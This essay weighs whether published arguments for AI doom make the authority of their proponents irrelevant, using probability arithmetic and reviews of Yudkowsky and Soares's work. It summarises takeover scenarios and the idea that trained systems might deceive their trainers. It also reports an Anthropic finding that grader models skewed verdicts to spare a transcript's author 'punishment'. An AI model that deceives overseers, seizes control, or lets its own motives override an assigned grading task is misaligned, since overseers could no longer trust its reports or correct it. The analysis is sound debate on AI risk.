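# Whether published arguments for AI doom make the authority of their proponents irrelevant

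## The claim that argument screens off authority

Some researchers and writers expect advanced artificial intelligence to kill everyone on Earth. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did technical research on making such systems safe until about 2022 and has since turned to warning the public and governments. In 2025 they published their case in a book with an online supplement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that everyone will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI's essay *The Problem* sets out the institute's view. The outcome they expect is usually called doom, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Believers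 are people who assign doom a high probability.

Someone who must form a view on AI doom without having worked on the question can defer to the believers or read what they wrote. Deferring means moving one's own probability towards another person's because that person holds it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this reasonable, especially for people who know little about AI or have spent little time on the arguments. The author's later reflections on the post repeat two obvious reasons for giving Yudkowsky's estimates a lot of weight: he has probably thought about the topic more than anyone else, and he developed many of the first arguments.

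On the opposing view, such reasons no longer apply once the outsider has read the arguments. The standard statement of that view is Yudkowsky's own short essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). It makes a general claim about evidence, using examples about rocks, physics and a wet sidewalk, and is not about AI.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and screening off

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Odds compare the probability that the claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

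dkl9's *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* restates a definition on which an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, an outsider who thinks doom is 10% likely might hear that a serious researcher expects it. If the researcher is three times as likely to expect doom when it is coming as when it is not, the outsider's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a credence of 25%. A ratio below 1 would lower the credence, and a ratio of exactly 1 would leave it unchanged.

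The outsider can multiply by the likelihood ratio of a second piece of evidence only if that ratio was calculated given the first piece, because the first may already provide some of the information in the second. In the extreme case, the second adds nothing. A fact C screens off B from A when, once C is known, learning B no longer changes the probability of A. In symbols, P(A | B, C) = P(A | C), where the bar means "given". B then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who already knows C.

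### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky begins with two scenarios in which a listener, Arthur, judges the claims of two speakers. In the first, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a counterintuitive assertion about rocks without giving an argument, and Arthur assigns a probability of 90% to Barry's and 10% to Charles's. In the second, David and Ernie make claims about physics. David gives a detailed explanation with references, while Ernie's argument contains several leaps of faith, and both say that this is the best explanation they could give to anybody. Arthur assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

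So far, authority and argument look interchangeable. Arthur then learns the arguments in the first case and the credentials in the second. Barry and Charles write out full technical cases that turn out equally good, and their references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have about the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Arthur now has almost no reason to believe Barry over Charles, but he still has a strong reason to believe David over Ernie. The argument therefore still matters to someone who already knows the speaker's authority, while the authority adds little once the argument is fully known.

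It would be easy to conclude that argument and authority are different kinds of evidence and need different rules. Yudkowsky's answer is that ordinary probability already allows for the difference, and the sidewalk is there to show how. A sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time. The sidewalk becomes slippery one minute after it starts and stays so until just after it stops, so given that the sprinkler is on, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 90%. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so given only that it is night, the chance is 9%. Given both facts, it is 90%. Nobody could have derived that last figure from the first two alone, since they leave open how night and sprinkler bear on each other. The causal chain settles it:

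Night → Sprinkler → Slippery

Night affects the sidewalk only by way of the sprinkler, so whoever knows that the sprinkler is running can forget what time it is. The technical name for the rule that lets one read such independences off a diagram of causes is d-separation, and Yudkowsky refers the reader to two books by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the details. For expertise he draws this chain:

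Truth → Argument Goodness → Expert Belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to come round. Arthur, hearing only that Barry believes something, reasons backwards: there is probably some good argument behind the belief, and so the claim is probably true. The inference runs from effect to cause this time, but the blocking works the same way. A smoke alarm is evidence of fire because alarms respond to smoke, and a person who is looking at the smoke learns nothing further about the fire from the noise. Hence Yudkowsky's equation:

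P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Invented figures show what the equation implies for an outsider who starts at 10%. Suppose the arguments for doom come in three strengths, and the researcher's response depends only on their strength.

| Strength of the argument | Chance of it if doom is coming | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it convinces the researcher | Outsider's credence after reading it |
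|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 5% | 10 | 90% | 53% |
| Middling | 40% | 20% | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Weak | 10% | 75% | 0.13 | 10% | 1.5% |

Averaged over the three rows, the researcher ends up convinced 66% of the time if doom is coming and 22% of the time if it is not. This is the same ratio of 3 as before, and it raises the credence of an outsider who has read nothing from 10% to 25%. Suppose the outsider then reads the argument and judges it middling. Their credence should fall to 18%, because the researcher's conviction was evidence of a stronger argument than the one they found. In the middling row, the researcher has an even chance of being convinced whether doom is coming or not, so the opinion adds nothing to the factor of 2 from the argument itself. Multiplying that 2 by the earlier 3 would give 40%, but it would count the argument twice, once as read and once as reflected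 in the researcher's opinion.

### Conditions and concessions

The equation holds for the complete argument that persuaded the expert, provided the listener judges it correctly. Yudkowsky states both requirements in the essay. The speaker must have given the best case available, with every inferential step he took and all the support he relied on, including any authorities he had listened to. The listener must know enough to follow it. Without that knowledge, a technical case amounts to "impressive noises", and how much Arthur believes them will rightly depend on who is making them.

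Yudkowsky then concedes that in practice nobody can do without authority altogether. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't learn what a speaker missed from the evidence the speaker did consider. Arguments also rarely reduce to pure mathematics, and judging the strength of an informal step may take intuitions that the listener could not reproduce without the same thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky gives the example of E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote on the foundations of probability. If the two made the same statement about Bayesian probability, Jaynes would deserve slightly more credence, because fifty additional years of work "should not count for literally zero influence". Yudkowsky considers this advantage small and easy to overturn, and mentions that he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

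The error in the book is a convenient example because algebra comes close to meeting both requirements: the whole argument is on the page, and a competent reader can check each line. It is little help in judging how large the advantage should be when an argument consists mostly of informal steps. Yudkowsky is more cautious in the next essay of the series, *Hug the Query*, where he accepts that sometimes the listener lacks the background or the time, or the speaker has private information. He thinks it is then worthwhile to judge the speaker's rationality instead, but with a sense that something is missing.

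### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the first requirement in the comments under *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He wrote that full cases with references and a substantial audience able to understand them can be found only in a few technical areas, and that people in those areas seldom bother to write them. Even when someone seems to have done so, the arguments presented are often "only a small fraction of what convinced someone". Another commenter made the same complaint about the diagram, which has one box for the argument even though the reasons an expert gives are never quite the same as those that convinced the expert.

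Yudkowsky replied that this was surely true, but he defended the essay's advice on a different ground, that people by default give authority too much credence when they could partly evaluate the arguments. He pointed out that experts follow the herd and that errors in mathematics go unnoticed. He granted that it is a mistake to trust a non-expert's plausible talk over mathematics one cannot follow, but thought it generally wiser to rely more on argument wherever possible. He also said the advice fails for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do worse than people who try to work out which authority to trust.

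The reply is much weaker than the equation, which implies that the outsider should give the expert's opinion no further weight. The reply implies only that the outsider should give it less weight than people usually do. That is an empirical claim about people's habits, and other readers disputed it. One saw no overall bias in either direction. Another, writing in 2024, thought the bias now ran the other way, because much of the public distrusts experts, popular cranks debate better than experts do, and audiences wrongly believe that they can follow technical arguments.

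Yudkowsky's global warming exception matters more for this dispute. He made it depend on how many separate observations bear on a question. His advice therefore applies if the case for doom rests on a few steps that a reader can hold in mind, but the exception applies if the case rests on many scattered observations about how AI systems and institutions behave.

Hanson's point also fits into the arithmetic. Write the outsider's final odds as a product:

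odds on doom = starting odds × ratio for the published case × ratio for the believer's conviction, given the published case

The claim that argument screens off authority means that the last factor equals 1. Suppose instead that the believer had further, unpublished reasons, and that among people who know the same published case, 60% would be convinced if doom were coming and 40% if it were not. The last factor is then 1.5, and an outsider who found the published case middling can move from 18% back up to 25% without making a mistake about probability.

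### Noise and bias

A reader later asked Yudkowsky where he got such strong claims about the causal structure of scientific discourse. He called them obvious first approximations, above all to the normative structure, that is, to what ought to move people's beliefs. One cannot make a physical theory true by giving its supporters more authority, nor does the expert's standing make the arguments any better, though it may make them look better. He accepted that much besides valid argument shapes what experts think, and sorted it into influences that we cannot predict, which he called noise, and influences that we can predict systematically, which he called bias:

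Truth → Argument → Expert Belief ← Noise, Bias

The new boxes make a large difference for an outsider who has not read the arguments. Suppose that half of all researchers like the one in the table would have come to believe in doom whatever the argument was like. The researcher's conviction is then 83% probable if doom is coming and 61% probable if it is not. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4, so learning of the conviction raises the outsider's probability of doom from 10% to only 13%. Once the outsider has read a middling argument, the probability is 18%, as before. The equation still holds because both new arrows point into the expert's belief and neither comes from the truth.

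An outsider's assessment of the argument does change what the outsider may conclude about the expert. The 2007 essay's second example illustrates this with two dice. Learning that the first die shows 6 doesn't help predict the second, but if the sum is also known to be 7, the second must show 1. Two unconnected causes of one result become informative about each other once the result is known. In the extended diagram, the result is the expert's belief, and its causes include argument and bias. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of being biased in the way just described. If the outsider knows that this researcher is convinced and also finds the argument weak, the probability of bias rises from 50% to 91%.

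That inference is only as reliable as the diagram, which omits any reasons the expert has but has not stated. If an outsider finds a believer's written argument thin, something else probably convinced the believer. It might be bias or, on Hanson's account, just as easily the larger part of the believer's evidence. The outsider has reason to discount the belief in the first case and to give it weight in the second, but cannot tell which case applies by rereading the argument.

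### The claim in the dispute over AI

The principle came up in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the institute's appeal for $6 million on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called Yarrow argued that Yudkowsky has no education or research experience in deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI systems, and that some experts in the field say he does not know what he is talking about.

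Duncan Sabien, who then worked for MIRI, also appealed to expert opinion in his reply. He wrote that one can find somebody with credentials who will say almost anything, so the responsible course is to look at the balance of expert opinion, which he described as fairly split. He added that plenty of respected figures think Yudkowsky is worth hearing, and named Geoffrey Hinton as one whose judgement he trusts. Yarrow replied that, as far as he knew, Hinton had commented only on the general risk and had never vouched for Yudkowsky's understanding of deep learning.

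Another commenter, who took the risk seriously, also rejected the appeal to expert opinion. This person wrote that anyone who paid attention between 2005 and 2015 could see that extinction from AI was a serious matter, even though most experts did not care at the time, and that it would be no comfort if today's experts were still dismissive. Sabien agreed. He wrote that someone who feels equipped to look at the arguments "doesn't need any argument-from-consensus", and that his earlier remarks were for people who were going to defer anyway and ought to do it sensibly. He edited the earlier comment to make that clear.

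As a pair of rules for two kinds of reader, this is consistent and close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. It is looser in that Sabien asks only that the reader feel able to follow the argument, whereas Yudkowsky required that the listener be able to. The 2024 reader complained of this gap between feeling able and being able. Sabien also wrote in the same thread that he "emphatically does not understand all things that Eliezer Yudkowsky understands". If that holds for an employee who knows the published case well, then some of what persuades Yudkowsky may be missing from that case, or may not come across to a well-informed reader. Either would leave the last factor in the product above at something other than 1.

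Believers also can't use the principle only when it suits them. In the table, learning that a researcher has looked at the argument and remains unconvinced lowers the outsider's credence from 10% to about 5%. Once the outsider has read the argument and found it middling, the credence is 18% whether that researcher is convinced or not. So an outsider who meets both of Yudkowsky's requirements should give no weight to his lack of formal training or to the deep-learning experts who dismiss him. The same outsider should set aside the endorsement of the book by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, which MIRI mentions in its appeal, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which MIRI quotes with the remark that senior researchers widely endorsed it. The outsider should also set aside Sabien's point that a split among experts on a question of survival is itself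 alarming, because it too relies on what experts think and not on why they think it.

Objections to the arguments themselves still matter, and an outsider has to weigh them whoever makes them. Yarrow also raised some of these, objecting that Yudkowsky's case relies on loose analogies and that no argument about every conceivable form of advanced AI could succeed without specific assumptions about how the technology works. The box marked "argument" in Yudkowsky's diagram stands for how good the arguments are once everything relevant, including the replies, has been considered. Someone who has read the believers' book but none of the replies to it does not yet know this. For that person, a sceptical expert's opinion is still evidence, because the expert may know of a reply that the book leaves out.

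## Establishing what the published case contains

Argument can screen off authority only when an outsider has the complete argument. The outsider therefore has to find where the believers wrote down their reasons and check whether those reasons support the confidence they express. For years there was no good place to start. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, most of Yudkowsky's reflections on AI were scattered through the 1.2 to 1.4 million words of his Sequences, the essay series that includes *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Much of what other people wrote about them was technical and assumed that readers knew his concepts. Two later texts, a 2022 essay and the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, bring the case together.

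### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky begins *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* by explaining why it is badly organised. He had tried several times to write an orderly account of why artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of thinking) would kill everyone. But readers have different ideas of why they would survive, and some get angry if he doesn't address theirs first. He gave up and published what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing. Near the end he says that other work had kept him from writing it for about five years, so by his own account the public case had long been less complete than his reasons.

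The preamble also limits what the list covers. Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept orthogonality, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. He refers anyone who doesn't accept them to some other introduction. He sets a low standard for success at alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that people can survive. He would accept an AGI that performed one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

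The list has 43 points. In the first nine, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can avoid it by building only weak systems. In the next 27, he argues that known methods of alignment would fail, and in the last seven he criticises the people working on it. He attributes most of the danger to the need to succeed on the "first critical try". People can study weak systems safely, but if they make a fatal mistake with a system able to kill everyone, they cannot learn from it and start again.

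An outsider who understands every point on Yudkowsky's list still lacks something that, by his own account, helped him reach them. In the closing points, he writes that he worked all this out without anyone prompting him, and that the ability to notice such difficulties is an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he doesn't know how to teach. He says that reading the list cannot turn someone into a core alignment researcher, because such a person could have written it unaided. He also accepts that some of his analysis must be wrong, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction.

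### The book's argument in seven premises

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much easier to follow. The semi-outsider reviewer had wanted a simple, clear argument for a near-layman and mostly got one. Yudkowsky and Soares first set out the case, then tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and finally propose an international ban. They answer objections in the online supplement. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews both and quotes from them at length. Put as numbered premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

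1. Some company will build a superintelligence unless governments stop it. Nothing in physics rules one out, some companies openly plan to build one, and AI systems that do AI research could speed up the work.
2. Engineers grow such systems and do not design them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed makes it act as if it wants things, in the way that a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
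4. Training does not reliably produce the goals the trainers intended.
5. The developers will not correct this in time. A fatal flaw may appear only when the system is too powerful to stop, and people know too little to prevent every such flaw beforehand.
6. A superintelligence with unintended goals would see little use in keeping humans alive.
7. It would win any conflict with them, because it would think far faster, copy itself and use technology that humans have not discovered.

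The book's thesis is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, so it depends only on the last six premises. In a favourable *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) adds the condition about current techniques to the book's title and would also put "probably" before "dies". He otherwise agrees and considers the book the best long explanation of the view.

The believers state very high confidence in doom. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) finds MIRI cagey about its figure but puts it at around 95 to 99%. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the man had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a remark that Kraus calls premature.

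If an outsider gives each of the last six premises a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 53%. At 95% each it is 74%, and reaching 95% overall would require about 99% for each premise. This calculation somewhat understates the probability of doom, because doom could still happen if a premise fails. For example, if the first superintelligence lost its conflict with humanity, another company's might win a year later. Still, anyone who wants to defend 95% has to show either that each step is almost certain or that there are many such alternative routes to doom.

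### One premise taken apart

Alexander observes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on the premise that AI ends up with the wrong goals. The support for it consists of arguments, analogies and judgement.

The arguments are most explicit in the 2022 list. In training, an automatic procedure scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to raise the score. Because the score depends only on outputs, the procedure cannot distinguish a system with the intended goal from one with a different goal that happens to produce the same outputs. The second system might even be behaving well to deceive its trainers. When humans do the scoring, they make predictable mistakes, and a system that learns to satisfy them also learns to exploit those mistakes.

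Yudkowsky adds that beliefs and goals are corrected differently. A system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and training can use those failures to correct it. If a system's goal matches the score in every training case and departs from it only elsewhere, training has no such failure to use. Lastly, trainers have to work in situations where mistakes are not fatal, then rely on the results in situations where mistakes are fatal.

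A reader can check each of these steps. Together they show that good behaviour in training does not guarantee that a system has the intended goal, but not how often the goal will be wrong or by how much.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to suggest an answer. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced, but humans ended up wanting ice cream and using contraception. The book also includes several stories about Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink keeps humans in cages and makes them chat all day. With one added complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills the humans. With others, it wants meaningless strings of text that set off its sense of a good chat, or it wants angry partners. Alexander explains that the angry-partner version is meant to show that no sensible person forecasting how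 far goals could drift would have predicted anything as odd as what humans came to want.

Critics dispute how closely training resembles evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check the results or added clever test cases. The founders of the AI company Mechanize objected that evolution acts only on DNA, whereas training adjusts the whole network. This objection is weaker than it looks, because engineers choose a fairly simple scoring rule and a fairly simple procedure for applying it, rather than each adjustment. Both would fit easily into a genome. Evolution is therefore a useful warning that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it is a single case, and Yudkowsky himself describes it as the only one we know about.

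The rest requires the reader to judge how much it matters that trainers can test and correct a system, whether fixes that work on weak systems will still work on strong ones, and whether a slightly wrong goal would be fatal. Yudkowsky has firm answers to all of these questions. He asserts, for instance, that general intelligence has a fairly simple core while alignment has none, so ability will carry over to new situations better than good goals will. In the point about evolution, he writes that there seem to him to be "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again, but he does not give them there. This is one place where an outsider can see that his confidence goes beyond the written argument.

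### Christiano accepts the considerations and disputes the confidence

The most detailed early reply came within weeks from Paul Christiano, who shared many of the worries. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he drew on his own years of alignment research. He credits Yudkowsky with many good considerations and fairly clear arguments for them, but thinks Yudkowsky's confident assertions are "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

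This verdict does not come from unfamiliarity with the difficulties. Christiano cites a report by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, it discusses at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten are also on that list.

He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution because trainers can shape a system deliberately. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of them carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might fail only very far beyond present human abilities. His analogy is no more decisive than Yudkowsky's, but it starts from the same facts about selection and leads to a much more tentative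 conclusion. Yudkowsky's analogy alone therefore cannot justify near-certainty.

Christiano finds the same overreach elsewhere. Yudkowsky holds that humans could not check an AI's proposals for solving alignment, but Christiano replies that checking a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Yudkowsky is also fairly sure that nobody can train a powerful system by having it imitate human thought. Christiano finds this plausible, but after five years of progress in language models he puts the odds closer to 50-50. He also says Yudkowsky repeatedly identifies something that will matter in the long run and then simply asserts that it matters soon.

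Christiano's remarks about hope affect how the premises combine into a probability, because alignment can succeed, as well as fail, in more than one way. He thinks much of the chance of survival comes from worlds in which the problem turns out to be fairly easy. He also thinks the list does not address the most serious hopes for a solution. If he is right, an outsider who has read all 43 points has still not seen an argument against the proposals that matter most for the final probability.

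Much of the list seems to Christiano to rest on intuitions and ways of thinking that Yudkowsky feels the evidence supports, rather than on arguments Yudkowsky could state. Christiano adds that most of the arguments were not publicly available in a form that critics could examine. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces the dispute to differences over how fast AI will advance, the prospects of aligning systems built with roughly today's methods, and which kinds of argument deserve consideration. The two men would still disagree about which arguments deserve consideration even if each had read everything the other had written.

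### Whether the book closes the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares had three years and a whole book in which to answer the complaint about missing arguments. The reviews are useful to an outsider mainly because they identify steps the reviewers think are missing, and anyone can check whether those steps are in the text. Adding up the reviewers' verdicts would bring back the deference that reading the book was supposed to replace.

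Several reviewers singled out the premise that developers will not correct the problem in time. It depends on a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If AI improves gradually, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that an AI people can test without risking their lives is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the break should be so sharp. He guesses that they are thinking of the leap from chimpanzee to human intelligence.

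Alexander reached the same point through the Sable story. Sable becomes dangerous all at once because its makers have a new technique that lets it grow much smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander considers this an unjustified assumption that turns a gradual story into a sudden one. He writes that if the authors think such a jump is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have spent more time on it. He has argued with them about it before, but he still doesn't understand why they believe it and can only refer readers to their essay *Sharp Left Turn*. Alexander admires the book, recommends it to ordinary readers and puts his probability of doom below 25%.

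The 2022 list does give a reason for expecting sudden change. In it, Yudkowsky writes that fast gains in ability "seem likely" and could defeat many safeguards at once, as human technology outpaced evolution's control over human desires. Two premises that look separate in the numbered argument therefore both rest partly on the example of evolution, and someone who doubts that comparison has reason to be less confident in both.

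Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, liked most of the book, but his main disagreement was also on this point. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that the path from present systems to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk. The philosopher Will MacAskill had criticised the book in a short review, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on that reply, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40%. He had expected the book to make its authors' strongest case, but found the arguments worse than he expected. He took the book's position to be that present work on alignment is insufficient, and still saw no case for being so sure of that, given that near-human AI might help and developers might buy extra time.

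The defence is strongest in an exchange between Shlegeris and Bensinger in the same thread. Bensinger said that MacAskill seemed to agree with much that matters for policy, such as monitoring computing power and being ready to slow down, and that this agreement was far more important than whether the risk is nearer 20 to 50% or something worse. Shlegeris answered that the authors had chosen to centre the book on a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and that the book "fails to justify" it. Bensinger then called it reasonable to criticise that claim, but wanted critics to emphasise the points of agreement much more. He may well be right about policy, since a 20% chance of extinction would justify drastic measures. But agreement about policy gives an outsider no reason to raise their estimate from 20% to 95%.

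In a reposted *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes, the reviewer disputes a different premise, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. In a new preface, the reviewer reports later evidence from the AI company Anthropic that this may be starting to happen. When models grading transcripts learned that a negative verdict would mean "punishment" for the transcript's author, they gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time. When models with no memory of the first task learned that positive verdicts would bring the punishment, the share fell to 3%. The models apparently let concern for the author override the grading task. This supports the premise about wanting, although sparing someone punishment is hardly an alien motive.

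The founders of Mechanize complained more generally that the authors offer almost no empirical research. That alone doesn't refute the argument, because it concerns systems nobody has built, and some of the predicted behaviour might not appear in weaker ones. But without experiments, the authors' confidence has to rest entirely on their reasoning, and their reasoning about goals shows only that training doesn't guarantee a system will have the intended ones.

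Even the book's allies tend not to share its certainty. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier observes that Alexander and Mowshowitz both recommend it despite being much less certain of its main premise. Collier objects to this leniency because she thinks the details matter. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book against her and agrees that the details matter, but says Alexander's review probed the disagreements reasonably well.

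The text supports the claim that the risk is serious. A reader who already expects sudden jumps in AI ability could reasonably conclude that doom is very likely, but the text doesn't justify a probability of 95% for a reader who doesn't expect them.

### Overconfidence or missing reasons

Suppose an outsider reads everything and arrives at 25%, the upper limit of Alexander's figure, which is odds of 1 to 3. The low end of MIRI's range, 95%, is odds of 19 to 1, or 57 times higher. Some of that difference may arise because the outsider misread an argument or started from different assumptions. The rest means that the believers either are overconfident or have reasons they haven't published.

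The outsider need not choose between the two. If there is a 10% chance that the believers have good further reasons, which would justify 95%, and a 90% chance that they are merely overconfident, the outsider's credence should be 32%. If the chances are equal, it should be 60%. How far to defer therefore depends on which explanation is more likely, and these questions help to tell:

1. Is the missing step written down somewhere else? The supplement, the 2022 list and the essay on the sharp left turn all contain material that the book leaves out or shortens. If the step is there, the outsider should judge it directly.
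2. How do the believers respond when a critic identifies the gap? A new reason suggests that there was more behind the conclusion. Repeating the conclusion, or retreating to a weaker claim, suggests overconfidence. Silence shows little, since Christiano himself wondered whether Yudkowsky had the energy to write everything out.
3. Did the believers say beforehand that something was missing, and why? Yudkowsky did so in 2022, when he described an ability he could not teach. Others may withhold reasons deliberately. An explanation that appears only after a challenge deserves less trust.
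4. Are they surer of some premises than of others? People who follow evidence usually can name their weakest step. Near-certainty about every step, including those that rest on one analogy, is a mark of overconfidence.
5. Would the missing reasons show up in anything an outsider can check? Christiano argues that if twenty years of evidence really shaped Yudkowsky's intuitions, he should be able to predict some things better than people who lack them.

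For the sudden jump in ability, the answers to the first two questions are mixed. The believers did write about it in a separate essay, but Alexander, who knows that essay and has argued with them in person, still cannot follow the step. They may have an insight they have failed to explain, or they may be mistaken.

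## Assessing the arguments without being an expert

Anyone can read the case for doom, but an outsider who has finished the 2022 list and the book knows only how good the arguments seemed. The outsider may have missed a flaw in an argument that seemed convincing, or missed the point of one that seemed weak. Authority is irrelevant to a reader who knows how good an argument is, but a reader who has only an impression can still learn from someone whose impressions are more accurate.

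### A reader who is right 70% of the time

Suppose that a particular argument for doom has an 80% chance of being sound if doom is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. An outsider who knew for certain that it was sound would multiply the odds on doom by 4. This outsider doesn't know. They judge soundness correctly 70% of the time, so they approve of 70% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. The chance that they approve of this one is then

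if doom is coming: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

if it is not: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%

Their approval has a likelihood ratio of 62 to 38, or 1.63, so someone who starts with a probability of 10% should raise it to about 15%, although a sound argument would justify raising it to 31%.

Suppose an expert who judges soundness correctly 90% of the time reads the same argument and also approves. Assume that the expert and the outsider make mistakes independently, so that once the argument's soundness is fixed, one verdict carries no information about the other. Both will approve of a sound argument 63% of the time and of an unsound one 3% of the time. Double approval is then 51% likely if doom is coming and 15% likely if it is not, a ratio of 3.4, which raises the outsider's credence to 27%. The expert's approval has more than doubled the odds of doom for an outsider who had already read the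 argument and approved of it.

The expert's approval alone has a ratio of 2.85. Multiplying that by the reader's 1.63 gives 4.6, which exceeds the ratio of 4 for someone who knows that the argument is sound. The two ratios overlap because each approval is evidence about doom only insofar as it is evidence that the argument is sound. For the same reason, additional experts soon add little. A second expert's approval raises the combined ratio to 3.92 and a third's raises it to 3.99, but it can't exceed 4 however many experts approve. This limit applies if the experts know nothing else relevant to doom. The ratio approaches it more slowly if they share one another's errors.

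If one expert approves of the argument and an equally reliable expert dissents, their opinions cancel out. The approval multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 9 and the dissent divides them by 9, which leaves the outsider with a ratio of 1.63. If only the dissenter has spoken, the ratio falls to 0.48, and the outsider should then think doom less likely than before they read the argument, even though they liked it.

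If an author would endorse an argument whether or not it was sound, the endorsement is no evidence that it is sound. Most authors are close to this, since few people publish an argument they think is unsound. If an author endorses 95% of their own sound arguments and 80% of their unsound ones, the endorsement raises the reader's figure only from 1.63 to 1.78. An outsider therefore learns little about the 2022 list from Yudkowsky's endorsement of it. They learn more from Christiano's agreement that many of its considerations are good, because he was willing to reject other parts of the list.

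How much the expert adds also depends on the reader. The figures in this table are likelihood ratios for doom, and all assume that the expert is right 90% of the time and that the reader has approved of the argument.

| How often the reader judges correctly | Before hearing the expert | Expert also approves | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 1.63 | 3.40 | 0.48 |
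| 90% | 2.85 | 3.82 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 3.85 | 3.98 | 3.00 |

Someone who judges no better than a coin toss gains nothing by reading and should rely on the expert. A reader who is right 99% of the time already has nearly the whole factor of 4, and the expert's approval makes almost no difference. This is close to the case Yudkowsky's equation describes, although the expert's dissent would still lower the ratio to 3. At 90%, the reader judges exactly as well as the expert. If they disagree, the ratio is 1 and the reader's initial estimate doesn't change.

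### Experts, gurus and equals

The philosopher Adam Elga defends that last result as a general rule. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from the simpler case of complete deference to a weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, then so is his. He calls an advisor an expert, for the person deferring, when this holds for every claim H in her field and any set of probabilities P′ she might have:

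P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

Deferring in this way means trusting both her information and her judgement, that is, the way she forms opinions from the information. Sometimes only her judgement deserves the trust. Suppose that he has been secretly seeding the clouds and that she, unaware of it, puts rain at 5%. He should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew. With X for his extra information, the rule becomes

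P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

and the advisor is what Elga calls a guru. He thinks that real experts and gurus are rare. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. People should also doubt their own ability to pick good advisors. An outsider who took over Yudkowsky's 99.5% without further thought would be treating him as an expert in this strict sense, and would have to be ready to follow him to any other figure too.

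Elga proposes the equal weight view, which holds that if two people with equally good judgement have the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, each should think the other equally likely to be right. To argue for it, he imagines that you and a friend, whom you consider just as good a judge, watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Nobody tells either of you the results. If you could be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after many of them you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. That would be absurd even if you had in fact judged the races better, because all you have learned is that the two of you disagree.

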